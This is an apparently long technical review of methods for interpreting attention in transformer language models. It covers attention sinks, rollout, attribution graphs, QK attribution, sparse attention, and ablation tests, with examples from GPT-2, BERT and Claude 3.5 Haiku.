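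In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on the position, not the token there. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that in layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average weight of 0.56. Erasing the first token's embedding but keeping its positional information left the weight at 0.56. Giving the first token the second token's positional information reduced the weight to 0.02. An attention map of one of these heads would therefore label its darkest column with a word that has nothing to do with why the column is dark. Ran-Milo and colleagues add that other models develop sinks without the components responsible in GPT-2, so the mechanism must differ between designs.

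The usual explanation of sinks is that they let a head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the opening marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head adds a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and very little when it attends to the marker.

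Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require this arrangement. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. The attention weights must add up to 1 even where the output should be zero. Putting the weight on ordinary tokens would work only if the OV circuit turned their vectors into zero, but then the head could not output their average at the trigger. At every position except the trigger, a one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the opening marker, which has no content to average. For deeper models, the proof guarantees this only for at least one layer and one position. Attention that replaces the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the task without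 a sink.

Training experiments support this account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and gave some of them a gate, a learned multiplier that can reduce a head's output depending on the current vector. With one gate per head, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the models predicted text just as well. Sinks seem to substitute for a gate that the standard design lacks.

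Researchers disagree about why a model needs to reduce the output of so many heads. Barbero and colleagues think it prevents over-mixing, where repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker. They also found that small models developed more sinks when trained on longer texts. Sun and colleagues think sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough. In their experiments, the maximum length of the training texts made little difference, but sinks became rare when they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context. The two results on text length are hard to reconcile, though the models differed in size by a factor of almost 60. Both explanations imply that much of the weight on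 an attention map comes from heads that are contributing little.

Some sinks still affect a head's output, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the first token's value vector is short and tends to point away from those of other tokens, so it cancels part of what the head reads elsewhere. Suppose that along some direction the other tokens' vectors average 1.0 and the sink's is −0.2. The head's output along that direction is then zero when the sink has a weight of about 0.83. Increasing the weight further makes the output larger in magnitude, until it reaches −0.2 at a weight of 1.

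Some sinks also carry information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content. Tokens that attend to the same sink receive a similar contribution from it, and this grouping remains visible in the residual stream of deeper layers. The paper suggests that the do-nothing account is right for the first token but not for these later sinks. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studies models that process audio and video as well as text. It reports that even the short key vectors of sinks have structure, and that removing their main dimensions makes the models perform worse. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks by the length of their value vectors, which attention weights don't show, and counts only sinks with long value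 vectors as computationally active.

### When different weights give the same output

If contributions can cancel, two quite different patterns might produce the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call a head's attention weights identifiable if its output determines them uniquely. For example, if the transformed vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, then spread-out weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and sharply peaked weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 both send an output of zero to the rest of the model.

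In a long enough text, a head's attention weights can change without changing its output. Let n be the number of tokens and d_v the number of entries in each of the head's value vectors. A change to the weights has to satisfy d_v equations to keep the output the same, and one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. That leaves at least n − d_v − 1 independent ways to change them. In BERT, d_v is 64, so the weights can change this way in any text of more than 65 tokens, and a text of 512 tokens allows at least 447 independent changes.

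The possible changes may be small, since no weight can fall below zero. If one token has nearly all the weight, the other tokens' weights can hardly decrease. A large change is then possible only if some average of the other tokens' vectors is close to that token's vector. The sharp peaks that people tend to cite as explanations therefore often allow less change than diffuse patterns do.

Brunner and colleagues proved that on a long text, part of the attention pattern has no effect on the head's output, and the map doesn't show which part. This doesn't show that the model could have used the other weights, since its queries and keys produced one particular pattern. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which weights are unidentifiable only if the head's own computation could produce an alternative. The proof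 also differs from experiments that swap in other patterns to see whether the prediction changes.

They proposed removing that part and called the remainder effective attention. For the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 above, the effective weights are all zero, which is reasonable for a head that outputs nothing. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. The middle layers' peak on separator tokens disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that separators contribute little.

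Effective weights are harder to read than ordinary ones because, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes, they can be negative or greater than 1. If the three tokens have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective weights are 0.485, 0 and −0.485. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that people can't easily interpret such numbers as shares. The paper's alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the pattern that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. The resulting weights are unique for a given output and add up to 1.

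Efficient weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that they cannot. In the same example, the weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The middle weight is also a problem because it has risen from 0.01 to 0.33 even though the vector at that token is zero and contributes nothing. Brunner and colleagues had considered this version but rejected it because they did not see how to interpret it.

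Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on the kind of recurrent classifier that Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, and found that it left predictions practically unchanged. This was guaranteed, because efficient attention by construction leaves the attention layer's output the same. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether efficient weights explain anything better than raw ones.

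### What a position holds in the middle layers

None of these corrections helps if the token labeling a column doesn't match the information at that position. By the middle layers, earlier heads have added information from elsewhere in the text to the vector at "Sally".

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each token remains at its own position in BERT. They measured how sensitive the vector at a position is to each input token, then divided each sensitivity by the total to get that token's share. Their texts averaged 58 tokens. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

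These percentages are rough, because sensitivity to an input is not the same as the input's contribution. Information about the original token remains even in the last layer, where the position's own token has about six times the 1.7% share that an equal split among 58 tokens would give it. Brunner and colleagues found that a learned linear map could pick out the right token from its sentence for 93% of the vectors in that layer.

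The two findings are compatible. Recognising "Sally" requires only a trace that distinguishes it from the other tokens in the sentence, and the vector can hold much other information. When the token is easy to recover, the position's label is still accurate, but a head attending there may have taken something other than the token's identity.

How misleading the label is likely to be depends on where the added information came from. In BERT, most of it came from neighbouring words, although distant words contributed more in later layers. The position labelled "Sally" therefore often holds something like "visiting Aunt Sally", and the mistake is harmless. The mistake is more serious when the neighbour reverses the meaning, as "not" does. Sometimes the label doesn't help at all, such as when a head attends to the word "a" because that position stores a feature for Zambia.

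BERT's figures don't carry over directly to models like gpt-oss-120b. BERT reads in both directions, but these models read left to right, so the first "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt can't contain information from the words after it. In both kinds of model, the last position, which is where a left-to-right model makes its prediction, can draw on the whole prompt.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to repair attention maps by following the weights back to the input. If position 3 reads from position 2, and position 2 had earlier read from position 1, then some of what position 3 received should count as coming from token 1. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights A and computes

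Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where I, the identity matrix, stands for what each position keeps from its own residual stream. It then multiplies the tables for successive layers together.

Suppose that the input is "not", "safe" and a colon, after which the model must give a verdict. In layer 1, "safe" attends entirely to "not", and the other two positions attend to themselves. In layer 2, the colon attends entirely to "safe", and again the other positions attend to themselves. The table gives the shares of "not", "safe" and the colon, in that order:

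| Position | Â in layer 1 | Â in layer 2 | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "safe" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| colon | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |

The colon's row in the rollout is half the layer 1 row for "safe" plus half the layer 1 row for the colon. The raw layer 2 map suggests the model based its verdict on "safe" alone, while rollout gives "not" as much weight as "safe".

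Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After a phrase like "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They scored each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout.

The improvement was smaller when measured against gradients, where the correlation rose only from 0.46 to 0.54. For DistilBERT, a larger model tested on film reviews, both methods correlated poorly with gradients, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Attention flow, a variant that treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe instead of a share, did about as well as rollout on DistilBERT.

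Rollout corrects for one false premise but still relies on the other, that each attention weight is a share of the information moved. This ignores the length and direction of the vectors. Rollout also assumes a fixed, equal split between attention and the residual stream, although a head's output may be much shorter or longer than the vector it is added to. Averaging the heads counts a head that adds almost nothing as much as one that adds a lot.

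Sinks make these errors accumulate. Suppose that in every layer a position gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to itself. Under rollout, the position keeps 0.6 of its previous share in each layer, which leaves 0.6⁶, or about 5%, after six layers. Rollout assigns the other 95% to the first token, even if the value vectors there are close to zero and the heads moved almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in left-to-right models, simply because every later position can attend to them, and recommended correcting for this.

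Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer because it never uses the logits, so it can't separate tokens that favoured "Sally" from tokens that favoured "Mary". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores and gradients to produce a separate map for each answer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) addresses rollout's reliance on attention weights by measuring mixing with the vectors instead.

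Even an accurate account of the shares would leave a difficulty, because an MLP can combine "not" and "safe" into a feature that means "dangerous". A later head that reads this feature picks up a meaning that neither word has by itself.

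## Why a head attends where it does

A feature such as "dangerous" can also change where later heads attend, because it can enter their queries and keys. An explanation that starts from the attention pattern leaves out the computation that produced the pattern. The fourth premise, that no important step is missing, covers steps before the pattern as well as after it.

In some tasks, most of the explanation is missing without an account of why a head attends where it does. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, gives the example of multiple-choice questions, where the interesting logic lies in choosing which option to attend to.

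### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To explain a query or a key, researchers have to describe the vector it came from in terms people understand. Single neurons are poor terms for this because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder instead, which is a small network that rebuilds one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of features, using only a few of the many thousands available.

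A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the vector x that enters an MLP and predicts the vector y that comes out:

f = ReLU(x W_enc + b)

ŷ = f W_dec

Here f lists how active each feature is, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings the prediction ŷ close to y while penalising activity, so most features stay at zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) because an interpretable feature is typically a combination of many neurons, and each neuron's nonlinearity has to be accounted for. A transcoder feature has only one nonlinearity, the threshold that determines whether it is active.

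Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they put their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original model was very confident.)

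A substitute that agrees with the model half the time is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the logits of likely answers. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

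A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges that enter a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.

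### What freezing the patterns leaves out

The edges add up in this way only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. Suppose a feature at "Sally" has an activation of 2, a head attends to that position with a weight of 0.8, and the OV circuit passes on 0.5 for each unit of the feature. The edge is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. With the weight frozen, doubling the feature doubles the edge to 1.6. In the actual model, doubling the feature would also change the key at "Sally", which might raise the weight to 0.95 and the contribution to 1.9.

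Suppose another feature at "Sally" affects only the key. Without it, the head's weight on "Sally" would drop from 0.8 to 0.1, and the model might give a different answer. This feature has no edge through the head in the graph, because nothing passes from it through the OV circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own examples. The model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". They suggest that the word mainly affected the attention patterns, which are fixed in the graph.

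Freezing attention patterns is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats them as constants in its graphs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) do the same in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for building these graphs, and list explaining attention as future work.

Error nodes leave a separate gap in the explanation. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there, and nobody knows what its correction represents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the answer that passes through no error node. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", a GPT-2 graph made with CLT-Forge has a score of 0.77, so almost a quarter of the influence is untraceable. Even a high score leaves doubt about the mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure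 of how well transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs, and also examines whether the substitute model behaves like the original when it runs without error corrections.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Researchers can explain the frozen patterns separately, because the QK circuit's score for positions i and j depends only on the vectors x_i and x_j:

s_ij = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

Suppose that a sparse autoencoder has split both vectors into features:

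x_i = Σ_m f_m u_m + b + e_i

x_j = Σ_n g_n u_n + b + e_j

Each u is the direction of a feature, f_m and g_n are the activations at the two positions, b is a constant vector called the bias, and e is the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting these sums and multiplying out gives

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n (u_m W_Q W_Kᵀ u_nᵀ) / √d + terms that contain b or e

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derived a sum of this kind for GPT-2, and Kamath and colleagues call it QK attribution. The expansion is exact when it includes the terms with b and e. Models that normalise the vectors first, or rotate queries and keys according to position, need an adjusted formula.

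For example, suppose that two features are active on each side, with the activations in brackets:

| | Key feature C (3) | Key feature D (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature A (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature B (1) | 1 × 3 × −0.2 = −0.6 | 1 × 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 |

The third number in each product is the formula's bracketed term divided by √d. The score is 3.4, of which 3 points come from the pairing of A with C. Those points require both features, so removing either one removes all 3.

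Real attention scores also combine several independent matches. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended in "Aunt Mary", and the model continued with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side matched features for "the token after 'Mary'" on the key side. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. Pairings across these two matches, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, contributed little to the score.

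Once the important key features are known, researchers can ask what produced them. Ge and colleagues did this for a text in which "WebM" appeared once and GPT-2 had to continue a second "Web" with "M". A head in layer 5 attended from the second "Web" to the first "M", mainly because a "Web" feature in the query matched a "previous token is 'Web'" feature in the key. That key feature came mainly from a head in layer 2, which attended to the previous token because of features that collect positional information. Their procedure first traces an output back through OV circuits and transcoders with the attention patterns fixed, then traces the important attention scores in the same way, and alternates between the two.

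*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a different method, in which researchers choose the feature themselves. They collect keys that match the query in that feature and keys that don't, with everything else equal. They then average the products of query and key entries within each group, and the difference between the two averages isolates the directions the head uses to compare the feature. The method was accurate for a small trained head that had to match two hidden variables. Swapping two positions' keys along the directions for both variables moved all the attention from one position to the other.

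This method also shows how much of a score the chosen features leave unexplained. However, it can only find features that someone thought to look for, and it failed to recover the number of directions when the small head had too few dimensions to keep the two variables apart. How often this happens in large language models is an open question.

### Which head carried an edge

A model has hundreds or thousands of heads, so researchers also need to know which head's pattern to explain. An edge in an attribution graph doesn't identify the head, because it sums one feature's effect on another over every path between them.

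The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information has 13 ways to cross a layer: through any of the 12 heads or by staying in the residual stream. Five layers therefore allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, not counting the different positions at which a route could stop.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by cutting the routes at every layer. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. Information that passes through a head in layer 5 and another in layer 6 then has to go through a feature in between, which makes two edges instead of one. Within a single layer an edge has only three parts, which come from attention, the MLP and the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and the term for head h is its head loading:

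L_h = a_s a_t · A_h(s,t) · (v_s W_V W_O v_tᵀ)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, A_h(s,t) is head h's attention weight from the target's position to the source's position, and W_V and W_O are h's value and output matrices. The loading is large only if the head attends to the source's position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature.

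Kamath and colleagues no longer replace the MLPs with transcoders, so the MLPs become nonlinear again, and the part of an edge that passes through an MLP describes the MLP's behaviour only close to the given prompt. They accepted this limitation because the alternatives they tried accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Aunt Sally, World War II and the banana

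Kamath and colleagues applied head loadings and QK attribution to several Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combined a match for any name with a match for the names of aunts and uncles. The second match depended on an earlier step, in which other heads marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". Those heads attended there because first-name features in the query matched features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

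To test this account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads with large loadings. The heads could still copy whatever they read. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the feature guided the attention, because the intervention did not change the content at "Sally". They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated for the changed ones (self-repair). They did not examine the role of position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

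In the second case, the model was asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered "B". An ordinary attribution graph showed an edge from the "B" token to the answer. QK attribution showed that the heads responsible attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of the score came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend somewhat to attend to correct answers in any context, but they did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer.

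Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B and added it to those of A or C, again on the key side. The resulting changes in the model's answer supported their account. They then tried to find how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The feature seemed to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. The explanation therefore covers why the model attended to B, but not the earlier step in which it used its knowledge of history to recognise B as correct.

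In the third case, the model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. For both questions, the important edges came from similar features at "banana", many of them generic noun features, so the content that the heads read did not explain why the answers differed.

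The difference lay in which heads attended to "banana". At the color word, the combination of yellow and banana raised the attention scores of one group, the concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. Red and banana had the opposite effect. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit writes a feature for plausible properties of things, while a discordance head writes a feature for discordant statements. Later steps turn these features into "Yes" or "No".

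To test this, they weakened a yellow feature and added a red one in the queries of these heads, without changing the word "yellow" in the question. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up the output of just one head of either type also flipped the answer. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where the query contained a feature for numbers that are five apart.

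The banana case is the hardest to interpret from an attention map. A discordance head compares the color with the fruit when it sets its attention pattern, so whether it attends to "banana" affects the answer much more than the information it copies from there. A map would show only a large weight on "banana", which wrongly suggests that the model answered "No" because of information at that token.

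These are case studies of one model, on prompts that the researchers chose. The interventions make the accounts of these prompts credible, but Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only these roles on other text.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains attention scores, not the weights the softmax computes from them. A query feature that adds 2 to every score would rank near the top of the list for "Sally", although it changes no weight. A feature that lowers another name's score may matter more. Kamath and colleagues can compute such negative contributions, but they have to find the important ones by hand.

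*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ACC++, a method that works on the softmax weight itself, which is how much a head attends to a position. It uses singular value decomposition to split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. A candidate signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. The method estimates how much each signal contributed to the weight, then removes the largest contributors one by one, recomputing the whole row of weights each time, until the head no longer attends to the position. A signal that raises all scores equally gets no credit, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

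Applying this repeatedly to earlier heads gives a circuit for a single prompt. When Gemma-2 2B had to name the recipient of a gift, its circuits averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges. An earlier version of the method, which used a linear substitute for the softmax, produced 688 nodes and 7,086 edges. Franco and colleagues also found that circuits differed between prompts. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, depended on details of wording.

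The signals are directions in the head's own matrix and were not trained to be interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and Franco and colleagues counted the signal as interpretable if the description fitted its strongest examples significantly more often than random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, and they describe it as a way to tell signal from noise. ACC++ traces only attention decisions, so if an MLP wrote the signal, the circuit includes the MLP but doesn't show how it computed the signal.

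### Names before and after "and"

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used them to answer an open question about how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Earlier work had found that certain heads detect the repeated name and pass on a signal about its position, which helps later heads attend to the other name, but it had not established what the signal represented.

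The autoencoders suggested that the model represents whether a repeated name first came before or after the word "and". One feature was active when the name had come after "and", and others were active when it had come before. These features came mainly from a single head, whose attention pattern would have suggested the same behaviour in both cases.

The researchers tested this without relying on the autoencoders. They ran the model on prompts with different names and with extra text before and between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". They then copied the outputs of the two relevant attention layers at the repeated name into the original run. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where replacing those outputs with zeros counts as 0%. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The signal depends much more on "and" than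 on the distance between the names or their place in the text. Since 43% is well above zero, the signal probably depends on something else too.

The same researchers used QK attribution to see how a later head uses the signal. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in its attention scores across 100 prompts. These pairs raised the score of the name after "and" when the names were in one order and lowered it when the order was reversed. The researchers could not fully explain the task because the autoencoders for several other layers lost information that the model needed.

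On their own, attention-output autoencoders show what an attention layer outputs but not why its heads attended where they did. Jermyn and colleagues found them only moderately useful in attribution graphs, because the new features were often easy to guess from the old ones. The features also have no fixed link to heads, so different mixes of heads can produce the same feature on different prompts.

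### Training a model to attend to less

One reason why patterns are hard to trace is that so many heads contribute a little to each edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model to avoid this. They add a gate to each pair of positions in each head, which is either open or closed:

output at i = Σ_j z_ij a_ij (x_j W_V) W_O

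The gate z_ij is 1 with a probability that depends on the query and key, and 0 otherwise. A head with all its gates closed outputs nothing, which the softmax alone doesn't allow. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's text predictions almost as accurate as before.

Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. The loss, which measures prediction error, rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour when it copied a string of letters.

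Attribution graphs were also easier to explain in the sparse model. Explaining 90% of the attribution along an average edge took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The keys of these five heads depended on features for both "opposite" and "large". Kamath and colleagues had found a similar mechanism in Haiku, where weakening the "opposite" features in the query made the model repeat the French word for "small" or give synonyms for it instead of its opposite.

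However, the sparse GPT-2 is a different model, and Wiegreffe and Pinter had already used an adversary to show that training can change where a model attends while barely changing its predictions. An explanation of the sparse model is therefore weak evidence about the original, though this doesn't matter to someone who uses the sparse model instead. Draye and colleagues tested attribution graphs only on GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo was too expensive. They also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations, and a sparse pattern still needs the same QK analysis as a dense one.

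### Replacing attention layers with simpler parts

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and train a substitute for its attention layers, as transcoders do for MLPs. They do this mainly because they suspect that heads are the wrong units to study. A head may do several unrelated jobs and may share a job with other heads, which researchers call attention superposition. If five heads share a job, no single head's attention pattern explains it, and each pattern also reflects that head's other jobs.

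Jermyn and colleagues built a substitute for attention heads called a multi-token transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one position and writes to other positions, following its own attention pattern, which is a learned combination of the original heads' patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and its features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens more often. This supports the idea that functions are spread across heads.

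Many features in an 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and its output changed sign where the sentiment flipped. But multi-token transcoders reuse the attention patterns of the original heads, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

To explain why a head attends where it does, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild its pattern from pairs of query and key features, with each query feature interacting with only one key feature. The simplest version did not reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand features for repeating earlier text, however many others were available. They suspect that the interactions behind a pattern may be too complex for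 one-to-one pairs to capture.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and let the substitute form its own patterns. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the 32 heads in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 smaller ones, of which 128 are active at any position. Each small head writes along only one direction, so its output is a single number:

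z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

where A_ij is its attention weight and v_j is the number it reads at position j. The terms of this sum show how much each position contributed, with a sign, so a large weight on a position with nothing to read no longer looks important.

For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads fetched information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. In Pythia-160M, about a quarter of the Lorsa heads were spread over several of the model's original heads. One that repeats "you" after words such as "thank" drew almost equally on two original heads.

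The queries and keys remain the weak point. He et al. found that Lorsa became much less accurate when they simplified its QK circuits, so groups of 64 or 128 small heads share the same query and key weights. The 32,000 Lorsa heads for a layer of Llama share only 256 QK circuits, and some groups have no obvious common theme. Most Lorsa heads were also never active, and part of the layer's output remained unexplained. Because the method treats each layer separately, it would miss a function that heads in several layers perform together.

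Lorsa and transcoders together can replace both kinds of layer. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has built such replacement models, and *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that uses them to draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each attention node comes with a list of the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attending from one position to another. A user can therefore trace an answer back through a head to the features that influenced where the head attended, which a graph with frozen patterns doesn't allow.

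However, the list explains the attention pattern of a Lorsa head, and He and colleagues report that Lorsa's QK circuits are not simply copies of the original ones. A Lorsa layer could produce nearly the same output as the original layer while attending for different reasons. Researchers can therefore use a complete replacement model to form a hypothesis about why the original attended where it did, but they have to test it by intervening on the original heads.

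## Testing whether an attention pattern causes the output

The third premise of the inference from pattern to output is that the output depends on what the head moved. An attention map and a list of the features behind it describe a single run, so researchers test this premise by changing something inside the model and recomputing the rest of the run.

### What to change in a head

The narrowest test, attention knockout, cuts a single connection. Researchers set one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, the same method that prevents models from attending to later tokens. The weight on that position becomes zero, so the head can no longer read from it.

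Knocking out a position before the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining positions. If four positions have weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, knocking out the first raises the others to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A change in the answer could therefore come from losing the first position or from the added weight on the others. Serrano and Smith's method of removing a weight and rescaling the rest is the same operation. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but they then sum to only 0.20, while softmax weights always sum to 1.

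Researchers can also replace the whole pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a test in which chosen heads give every available position the same weight. These heads still read from the text and write through their OV circuits, but they no longer favor any position. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested uniform weights, but they retrained the model, which let it adapt.

Changing the queries, keys or values separately gives more specific information, because only the queries and keys affect the head's pattern.

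| What changes | What stays the same | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| One connection | The other scores and all the values | The head needs to read from this position |
| The whole pattern | The values and the OV circuit | It matters where the head attends |
| A query or key | The values | This input determines where the head attends |
| The value at one position | The pattern | What the head reads there matters |
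| The head's whole output | The outputs of other heads in the layer | The head matters |

The claim that a model produced "Sally" because a head attended to "Sally" needs the first and fourth tests. Replacing the head's whole output is a less specific test because it also removes the information the head took from other positions.

### What to put in its place

Ablation replaces the original value with another, and the choice of replacement affects the result. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, so zero ablation removes that constant along with the information the head carried. The paper also reports that zero ablation gave noisy results.

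"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. The paper's task uses prompts with two names, one of them repeated, but the paper averages over prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for its answer.

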